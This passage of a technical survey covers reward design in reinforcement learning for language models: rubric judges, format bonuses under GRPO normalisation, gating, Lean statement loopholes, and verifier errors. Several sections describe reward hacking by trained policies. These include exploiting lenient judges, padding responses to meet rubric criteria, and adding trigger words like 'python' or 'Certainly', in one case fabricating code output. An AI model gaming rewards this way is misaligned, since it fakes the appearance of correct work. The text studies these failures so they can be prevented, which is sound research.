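The training used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then judged the responses independently. This separates reward failures where the judge misapplies the rubric from those where the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure the first kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had just started to satisfy according to its training judge, and calculated the weighted share that all three independent judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

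They sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size.

- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the response had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. So the problem seems to come from judging against rubrics in general rather than from one bad model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes a more controlled approach, planting known biases in a judge and observing when the policy starts to exploit them.

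Training with a stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In medicine, independent judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
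| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second group that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

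A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't deduct points for an error the rubric doesn't mention. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly argues for repairing rubrics before training starts, since changes to the training itself don't fix defects in the rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link with presence criteria as a correlation. They did not change the weights to see whether quality recovered, and they ran each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and they may dislike long answers more than doctors do. But a preference for short answers would not explain the rise in incorrect claims.

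In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between completeness and length in hospital cases. Their trained model scored 80.9% on completeness, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5, but its answers were nearly three times as long. Their rubrics also deducted points for unsafe content, and the trained model incurred these deductions slightly less often than GPT-5. Longer answers are therefore not necessarily less safe, although this compares two different models rather than one model before and after training.

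The judging errors probably carry over to mathematics more directly than the loss of quality does. If a checkpoint requires a proof that a sequence is bounded and periodic, a judge can easily give full credit for boundedness alone. A judge that fills in an unstated step does even more damage, because the purpose of a completeness reward is to find missing steps.

The loss of quality may be smaller for proofs than with the medical rubrics. A long proof can still be correct, but one false step can invalidate it, which is a clear reason for a good marking scheme to deduct points for errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also grades the proof as a whole, so extra correct statements cannot make up for a critical gap. A scheme that adds up points for stated lemmas is much more like the medical rubrics.

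### Learned step scorers

A learned step scorer, or process reward model, estimates whether each step of a solution is good. It needs no marking scheme and can give a training signal even when every final answer is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) uses one only when all rollouts fail the answer check, and the step scores then determine which steps to reinforce. If some rollouts pass and others fail, the policy learns from the answer check alone.

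This cautious design makes sense for completeness in particular. A common way to combine step scores into one reward is to multiply them, as one of *VeriGate*'s baselines does. Suppose a proof has two easy steps that score 0.95 each and a hard one that scores 0.6. The product is 0.54. Leaving out the hard step raises it to 0.90, unless the scorer detects the gap and lowers the score of a later step. If the scores were added instead, the policy could raise its reward by padding the proof with extra steps.

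### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the statement requires showing that x² = 9 has no solutions other than 3 and −3, a proof that omits this will fail, however convincing it sounds. Lean checks completeness exactly, as long as the training program rejects the "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a gap for later, and any new axioms that the policy adds.

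What it cannot check is whether the formal statement expresses the original problem. Here are two attempts to state the x² = 9 problem.

`(3:ℝ)^2 = 9 ∧ (-3:ℝ)^2 = 9`

`∀ x : ℝ, x^2 = 9 ↔ x = 3 ∨ x = -3`

Proving the first Lean statement shows only that 3 and −3 are solutions. Proving the second also shows that there are no others, which the problem requires. Lean will accept a complete proof of either, so a reward based on the first would give full marks to a proof that omits half of the required mathematics.

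Some faults are harder to see. The statement `16 / 64 = 1 / 5` looks false, but Lean can prove it because Lean treats these as natural numbers unless the statement specifies another type. Natural number division rounds down, so both sides equal 0. A statement can also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

"Find all" problems have a further loophole if the policy supplies the answer as well as the proof. Asked to find all x with x² = 9, it can answer "the set of all x with x² = 9" and prove that this is the set of solutions. The proof is complete and correct, but the answer only repeats the question. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict the form of the answer, for example by requiring an explicit list of numbers.

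It matters who writes the formal statement. If it comes with the data set, an error in it has the same effect as a wrong reference answer, and a person can check the statement once per problem instead of checking every proof. If the policy translates the problem itself, the reward encourages it to choose a statement that is easy to prove. SPRING has a version of this weakness. Its solver checks each step against the policy's own translation of the clues, so a mistranslated puzzle can still earn process credit, although SPRING scores the final answer separately. Ma and colleagues chose to grade proofs written in prose partly because automatic translation into formal languages is still brittle.

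## What happens when the components are added together?

Developers usually combine reward components in a weighted sum, with the largest weight on what matters most. But GRPO rescales the rewards in each group before updating the policy, and this can cancel the weights. A bonus one-tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer can then have an equal effect on the update.

### Weights in published recipes

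Published recipes differ widely in how much reward they give for things other than a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gave accuracy and format equal weight. *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to differentiate functions, and gave 1.0 for a correct derivative and 0.1 for putting it in a box. *SRPO* (2025), a training method from Kuaishou, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a partly correct one and 0.2 for format, and deducted 0.1 for mixing languages.

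*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) used six reward components for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A correct answer earned 2.0. A response could also earn 0.5 each for including all the tags, following the expected structure and giving a number, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block.

| Recipe | Right answer | Other components | Share of the maximum for a wrong answer with every bonus |
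|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Equal weight | Equal weight | 50% |
| Qasim and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9% |
| *SRPO* | 1 | 0.2, with a deduction of 0.1 for mixed languages | 17% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, word problems | 2.0 | 1.7 | 46% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, code | 1.0 | 2.1 | 68% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a constant added to every rollout's reward has no effect in GRPO. Xie and colleagues' scores for logic puzzles give a well-formatted wrong answer a negative total, but adding one point to every score would not change training. The important comparison is between how far a bonus can separate two responses' scores and how far correctness can.

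Large bonuses also make the reward curve a poor guide to accuracy. In Ghosh and colleagues' GSM8K runs, a 7-billion-parameter model earned the most reward, but a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered the most problems correctly. The bonuses for tags and structure are together worth as much as 50 percentage points of accuracy, so a model that follows the format well can earn more reward than a more accurate one. This may explain the GSM8K result, since the smaller model rarely produced well-formed reasoning tags on the coding tasks.

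For code, they doubled the correctness reward to 2.0 after one model got worse during training, but the bonuses still slightly outweighed it. The model's success rate on a single attempt then rose by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, while its success rate over five attempts fell on two of the three. Training fewer of the model's layers had already recovered much more of the loss, so these results are little evidence that the new weight helped.

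### How a bonus of 0.1 can match a right answer

Suppose all four rollouts in a group are wrong, two are well formatted, and good format is worth 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two right answers and two wrong ones, scored 1 and 0, gets the same advantages. Reducing the bonus to 0.001 doesn't help, because the rewards' differences from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

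Now suppose that one rollout is right and well formatted, two are wrong and well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. The rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.72, the well-formatted wrong answers get −0.50 each, and the badly formatted one gets −0.72. Good formatting now raises a wrong answer's advantage by only 0.22, compared with 2 when every rollout was wrong.

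A small weight therefore protects the correctness signal only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If all four answers are right but two lack the bonus, those two get −1, as if they were wrong.

The division by the standard deviation has a milder effect when the reward is just 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* notes that it inflates the advantages in a group that splits seven to one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the effect for very large groups. An improvement on a problem with success rate p gets a weight of

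w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. This multiplies the difference by 2 when half the rollouts succeed and by about 7 when 2% do. In a group of eight, the multiplier is at most about 3, because the smallest standard deviation above zero is about 0.33, from a single success or a single failure. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the average multiplier in groups of eight and found 2.84 on its hardest prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of only 17%.

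A format bonus of 0.1 removes that limit. If only one of eight wrong rollouts is well formatted, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.033, and GRPO divides by it, which multiplies the differences between rewards by 30. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the update gets noisier as the variance of the rewards gets smaller. That should matter less for a tag check, which always gives the same result for the same text, than for a bonus from a model judge whose scores vary at random.

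Amplifying a format bonus can help a policy that can't yet solve a problem learn to put its answer where the verifier will find it, and once every rollout does so, the bonus cancels out. But amplification also makes the wrong reasoning in a correctly formatted response more likely. A bonus that keeps varying across rollouts, such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, is more worrying because GRPO can keep magnifying tiny differences in the bonus between wrong answers.

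Groups with no right answers are common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group will fail about 72% of the time. Some training methods discard groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, but a formatting bonus can keep an all-wrong group in training, because rollouts with different formatting earn different totals.

In *SRPO*, nearly half the groups had identical rewards, typically on problems that the policy always solved. *SRPO* removed those problems but kept the ones that every rollout failed, for two reasons. The first is that the policy may learn to solve them later, which is a good reason. The second is that their rewards vary, but under *SRPO*'s scoring that variation can only come from partial credit, format or language mixing. A developer who wants updates to reflect correctness should filter on the correctness score alone.

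### Changing the normalisation

The simplest change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") to stop GRPO from giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They also removed a division by response length, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers.

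Their analysis mainly concerned a single correctness reward, but dropping the standard deviation also preserves the weights when there are several components. In the all-wrong group above, the advantages become +0.05 and −0.05, a tenth of the ±0.5 that a correctness reward of 1 would produce. Another algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this gives the same advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, so RLOO also preserves the weights.

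Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the division but apply it to each component separately. Their method has three steps.

1. For each component, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

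GDPO was designed to preserve information that GRPO loses. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better rollout the same advantage whether it scores higher on format alone or on both format and correctness. With equal weights, GDPO gives it twice the advantage for scoring higher on both as for scoring higher on format alone, before the final rescaling.

The weight has to be applied in the second step. If the developer builds the 0.1 into the format reward instead, the first step cancels it in every group, including the mixed groups where GRPO would have preserved it. The next table applies each method to the two groups from the earlier example, leaving out GDPO's final rescaling.

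| Method | All wrong: tidy, untidy | One right: right, tidy wrong, untidy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1, −1 | +1.72, −0.50, −0.72 |
| No division | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.775, −0.225, −0.325 |
| GDPO, weight of 0.1 applied in step 2 | +0.1, −0.1 | +1.79, −0.52, −0.75 |
| GDPO, 0.1 left inside the reward | +1, −1 | +2.31, 0, −2.31 |

In the last row, training no longer discourages a well-formatted wrong answer, and it discourages a badly formatted one as strongly as it encourages the right answer.

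Liu, Dong and colleagues also say that GDPO can learn from groups in which the totals tie. In their example of three rollouts, two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. GDPO with equal weights doesn't help here, because the two components are exact opposites and their normalised values cancel just as the raw ones do.

Their experiments compare the methods on a task where the model must call software tools in a set format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

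| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the model needed the division to amplify the format reward. Few responses had the right format at first, and the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward. The model may therefore have learned the format mainly from groups in which all responses scored the same on correctness, because the division magnified the small difference that remained. Removing the division preserves the developer's weights, but the weight on format may be too small to teach it.

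One weakness of GDPO is that a rollout can get a large penalty for failing a component that almost every other rollout satisfies. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on a small constant in the denominator to handle a format reward that hardly varies. The constant prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal, but when one rollout in 16 breaks the format, that rollout still gets −3.87 from the format component before weighting. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the final rescaling for correlations between components, but it does not claim to improve on GDPO in every case.

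### When is a bonus guaranteed to be harmless?

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and there is an older theory of when it is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that a bonus never changes which policies are best if it has a particular form. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state s. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

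F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, and equals 1 if there is no discount. They also showed that no other form is safe for every possible task.

The guarantee holds because the bonuses cancel. Suppose writing down the right equation raises the potential from 0 to 0.5, which adds 0.5 to the reward. The potential returns to 0 when the response ends, which subtracts 0.5. With γ = 1, the bonuses along any response add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The starting potential is the same for every response to a given problem, and the final one is always 0, so the bonuses change every policy's average reward by the same amount.

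A format bonus can rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one because the bonus stays in the total reward. Suppose one policy is right 60% of the time and never well formatted, while another is right 55% of the time and always well formatted. With 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format, the more accurate policy averages 0.60 and the less accurate one 0.65. The highest-scoring response is still both correct and well formatted, so the bonus does no lasting harm if the policy can learn to be both. The danger is greater with a bonus that conflicts with accuracy, such as one for short responses.

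Potential-based shaping has no effect if GRPO gives each response a single total score. The shaping adds the same amount to every response in the group, and subtracting the mean removes it. It can guide learning only if the algorithm credits individual steps. A bonus that does change the scores within a group is therefore not potential-based shaping and needs to be justified by experiment.

The experiments are not very encouraging. Qasim and colleagues tried three additions to their simple reward: 0.2 for naming the right rule of calculus, 0.3 for using the solution to an easier part of the problem, and 0.1 for each correct step. To differentiate sin(x²), for example, the model could get the 0.3 for using the fact that the derivative of x² is 2x. Together, the three additions raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.6%.

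The test had 100 problems, so the gain is about one problem, and the 0.2 points attributed to naming the rule would be a fifth of a problem. Ordering the training problems from easy to hard gained 9.4 points over a random order. The added reward terms also had little chance to dominate the reward, for better or worse. The model solved 57% of the problems before training, and if that rate applied to every problem, about 86% of its groups of four answers would include both right and wrong ones. Extra terms might matter more on problems the model rarely solves.

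### Paying a bonus only for right answers

A *gate* gives one reward component only if another is satisfied. If a rollout gets the 0.1 for format only when its answer is right, the four wrong rollouts all score 0 and the spurious advantages disappear. Gates can also work the other way round, as in Xie and colleagues' puzzles, where the program checks the answer only if the format is correct.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a gate on mathematics problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to keep its responses short within about 100 of the 500 training steps, and its correctness reward dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, because staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly.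 Normalisation cancelling the weights can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO applies its weights after normalising and changing them still had little effect.

They then paid the length reward only for right answers. The average in the last column is over AIME and four other mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
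| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate helped on AIME with both methods, but with GRPO the gains and losses across the five benchmarks cancelled out. One possible reason is that GRPO gives the only right answer in a group the same advantage whether or not it also earns the length reward. GDPO doubles that advantage if it does, so the gate puts more emphasis on being right. AIME has only 30 problems, so the average gain of 1.4 points is more reliable than the 4.6-point gain on AIME.

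A gate is even more attractive when the bonus comes from a judge's opinion of the reasoning. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on 105 three-part problems in which the last part usually asks for a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each response with a reference solution, decided whether it was correct, and gave the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. The reward was

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise

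Tu, Li and Wen tested a reward they called a hard gate. A correct response earned between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one earned nothing, however good its reasoning looked. They compared the hard gate with a soft gate, which let wrong responses earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum.

| Reward | Accuracy | Wrong responses with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0% |
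| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The gaps of 4.35 and 6.52 points amount to two and three problems on a 46-problem test. Accuracy with the hard gate varied by two problems between training runs. A benefit is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

"Reward-hacking rate", Tu and colleagues' name for the last column, is too strong. Their instructions to the judge limited wrong responses to a score of 3, so these were middling scores, and a proof with one bad step may deserve one. Rewarding so many wrong responses is still a problem. With the same weights and no gate, a wrong response with a score of 3 would earn 0.3.

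They also used groups of only two rollouts, where GRPO turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. Without a gate, a wrong proof that looks slightly better than another wrong proof gets the same +1 as a correct proof paired with a wrong one. The hard gate prevents this, but two correct proofs with process scores of 3 and 4 still receive rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, so the first gets an advantage of −1. The gate also depends on the judge to decide correctness, because most of these problems ask for a proof and have no short final answer that a program could match. If the judge accepts a convincing but invalid proof, that proof receives both parts of the reward.

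### What a gate costs when right answers are rare

A gate on correctness removes every bonus from a group with no right answers, so the policy learns nothing from that group, including how to format its answers, build on partial progress or write more concisely. With a 2% success rate and 16 rollouts per group, 72% of groups have no right answers. The AIME results show part of this problem. When wrong answers no longer received a reward for being short, the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO.

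This drawback is greater in small groups. The model in Tu and colleagues' gate comparison solved 17.9% of the final parts before training. If that rate applied to every problem, both rollouts in a pair would fail 67% of the time. Their method reduces the drawback by including solutions to the earlier parts in the training prompts, which makes correct answers more common. The comparison used reference solutions written by experts, so it doesn't show how well a hard gate would work without them.

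It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each component whether to gate it on correctness. A small format bonus is often worth giving to wrong answers until the policy has learned the layout, because the verifier can't recognise a right answer without it. Bonuses for brevity or good-looking reasoning are better suited to gating, since a wrong response can earn them without getting closer to the answer.

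## How do verifier errors change what a model learns?

Weights and gates both depend on the verifier's verdicts, some of which are wrong. The harm depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs. A policy usually still learns from a verifier that makes random mistakes, though more slowly. If the policy can learn to trigger a mistake that earns reward, its accuracy may stop improving or fall almost to zero.

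### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Let c be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average proxy reward is then

E[proxy reward] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × c

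A wrong response earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. Every response gets the FPR at the front of the formula, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. What remains is the difference between correct and wrong responses:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts responses at random, and negative if wrong responses receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

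If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. If the policy is right half the time, the mean reward is 0.45, so a correct response scores 0.35 above the mean on average and a wrong one 0.35 below it. With a perfect verifier both distances would be 0.5, so the errors shrink the signal to 70% of its size.

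GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In very large groups, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the example, the gap is 0.7/0.497, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier.

### Do random errors change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means over a whole training run. They follow p, the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to a particular problem. In its simplest form, with small updates and a learning rate η, their equation is

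rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether wrong responses become more or less common. If J is positive, their share falls toward zero. If J is negative, their share grows toward one, and if J is zero, training has no systematic effect. When J is positive, its size affects only the speed of learning, so training with J at 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as with J at 1. The equation also implies that a policy with no chance of a right answer (p = 1) never learns, however good the verifier is.

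To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They used groups of eight rollouts and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
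| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for a verifier that favoured wrong answers only slightly. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer responses, and those that hit the length limit score 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

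The results are weaker evidence that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended. Their runs also omitted the penalty for drifting from the starting model that many GRPO recipes include. With such a penalty, their equations predict that training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J puts that point closer to the starting model, so more training would not close the gap.

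The two rows with J at 0.3 differ by 1.4 points. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, explains this gap better than the reason Rad and colleagues give. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, about 0.75 against 0.60 if every problem is equally hard, because most groups then earn no reward under the 70% false-negative rate. Rad and colleagues link the gap to their result that wrong responses die out faster, late in training, when there are no false negatives. That would favor the run without false negatives, but that run did worse.

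By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives at the same J once the policy is right more than half the time. So for random errors, the common advice that false positives are worse, which Gupta and Joshi repeat, probably holds only while the policy is weak.

### How much random noise can a model tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the most striking tolerance of wrong rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the reward of every rollout for a randomly chosen share of the problems, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of the problems flipped, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

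These are the highest scores each run reached on the test, so they overstate the performance of a run whose scores fluctuate. The starting score of 5% is also very low for this model. Zeng and colleagues measured an average of 40.3 for it on a set of mathematics tests. Much of the rise may therefore have come from learning to give an answer that the checker could read, and a weak signal may be enough to teach that.

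Lv and colleagues propose that rewarding responses with wrong answers is less harmful because they still contain useful reasoning. This is possible, but a positive J already explains why the model improved. It does not explain why a fifth of the signal did nearly as well within 150 steps.

It also doesn't explain the results for other models. Lv and colleagues say that Llama-3.1-8B tolerates noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. J is 0.4 at that noise level, twice the value at which Qwen did well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that models coped best with faulty rewards on tasks they were already good at. Lv and colleagues dismiss Llama as too weak at reasoning to be of much practical interest, but a developer who trains a model on a task that is new to it is in much the same position.

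The effect of noise also depends on whether it flips the rewards of whole groups or of individual responses. In experiments on code by Plesner and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, flipped whole groups because they expected individual flips to do little beyond slowing training. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting and no limit on how much one update could gain. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

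### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A rule-based verifier normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, so its mistakes follow patterns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on another feature of the response or problem, such as a format or keyword. A policy can learn to produce or avoid the pattern behind a systematic error, so the error rates change during training.

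Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can compute the exact answers, which let them run a true verifier alongside the faulty one. They trained the policy on the faulty verifier's rewards and used the true verifier to measure how many answers were right. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The table gives the percentage of 500 fresh problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

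| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| True verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common equation marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
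| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a *delay*, true accuracy rises more slowly than in the clean run but ends close to the same level. In a *plateau*, it stops rising well below that level, and in a *collapse*, it falls.

One of these results seems worse than a delay. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps. It did better when the verifier accepted half its wrong answers, which fits the prediction that false negatives do more harm than false positives once a policy is usually right. Qwen did better with the false negatives, but its two scores were only 1.9 points apart.

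The equation marker did little harm because the policy stopped writing equations in the rejected form and then learned from correct rewards. The 10% tolerance did much more harm. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so nearly every rollout earned a reward of 1. The advantages were then close to zero, so further training did little to make the answers more precise.

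For Qwen, even the plateau may overstate what training achieved. Sampling less randomly from the untrained model, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" wrecked it

Both rules accept any response that contains a particular word, so a policy could satisfy either by adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policy began its responses with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote code for the sum and, because it couldn't run code, made up the output. In one example it gave −33.0534 when the correct answer was 79.637.

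Language models learn words together with the kind of text that usually surrounds them, so rewarding a word also rewards that text. Egashira and colleagues measure how good the text is with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain t

A response's true advantage is the advantage it would get from the true verifier's rewards. Suppose two of four responses are right, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If "Certainly" appears in both right responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is the mean of their true advantages, (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If "python" appears in one right response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.33.

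The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. These four runs show the possible combinations.

| Trigger | Responses with it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase for each addition |
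| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and never answers |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Answers correctly without the phrase |

A phrase that tends to appear in good work becomes more common as good work does, even if the phrase is fairly rare at first. Eventually it earns full reward for nearly every response, and accuracy levels off. A phrase that tends to appear in bad work is dangerous if it is common, but mostly harmless if it is rare.

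Gupta and Joshi say that the loss in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but this product does not rank these four runs by accuracy loss. It is positive for the two runs that plateaued, slightly negative for the run with the harmless phrase, and more negative for the run that collapsed.

Responses containing "let me verify" always earned full reward. This did no harm, probably because correct answers earned full reward too and were more common. If the policy learns to answer correctly before it finds the trick, the trick earns it no extra reward. Consistent with this, the policy did not exploit the "python" rule when it worked only half the time, and learned almost as well as with the true verifier. The trick then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1. When the rule worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully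 collapse.

Some patterns that a verifier wrongly accepts are also hard for a model to produce reliably. Egashira and colleagues accepted every response whose length fell within a set interval. For most intervals, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Wide intervals, and intervals near the policy's natural length of about 300 tokens, were easier to hit and brought training closer to a plateau.

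### Why J misses the collapse

The "python" rule never rejected a correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J was 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative. The theory of random errors therefore predicts that, at worst, the policy would learn nothing. Instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20% to 0.6%. The theory assumes that every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted, but this rule always accepted one kind of wrong response and always rejected the others.

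Moya and colleagues analyse a case closer to this one, in which the verifier accepts every correct response and a fixed set of wrong ones. If a is the share of responses the verifier accepts and h is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, true accuracy is a(1 − h). It falls whenever the loss from a rising h outweighs the gain from a rising a.

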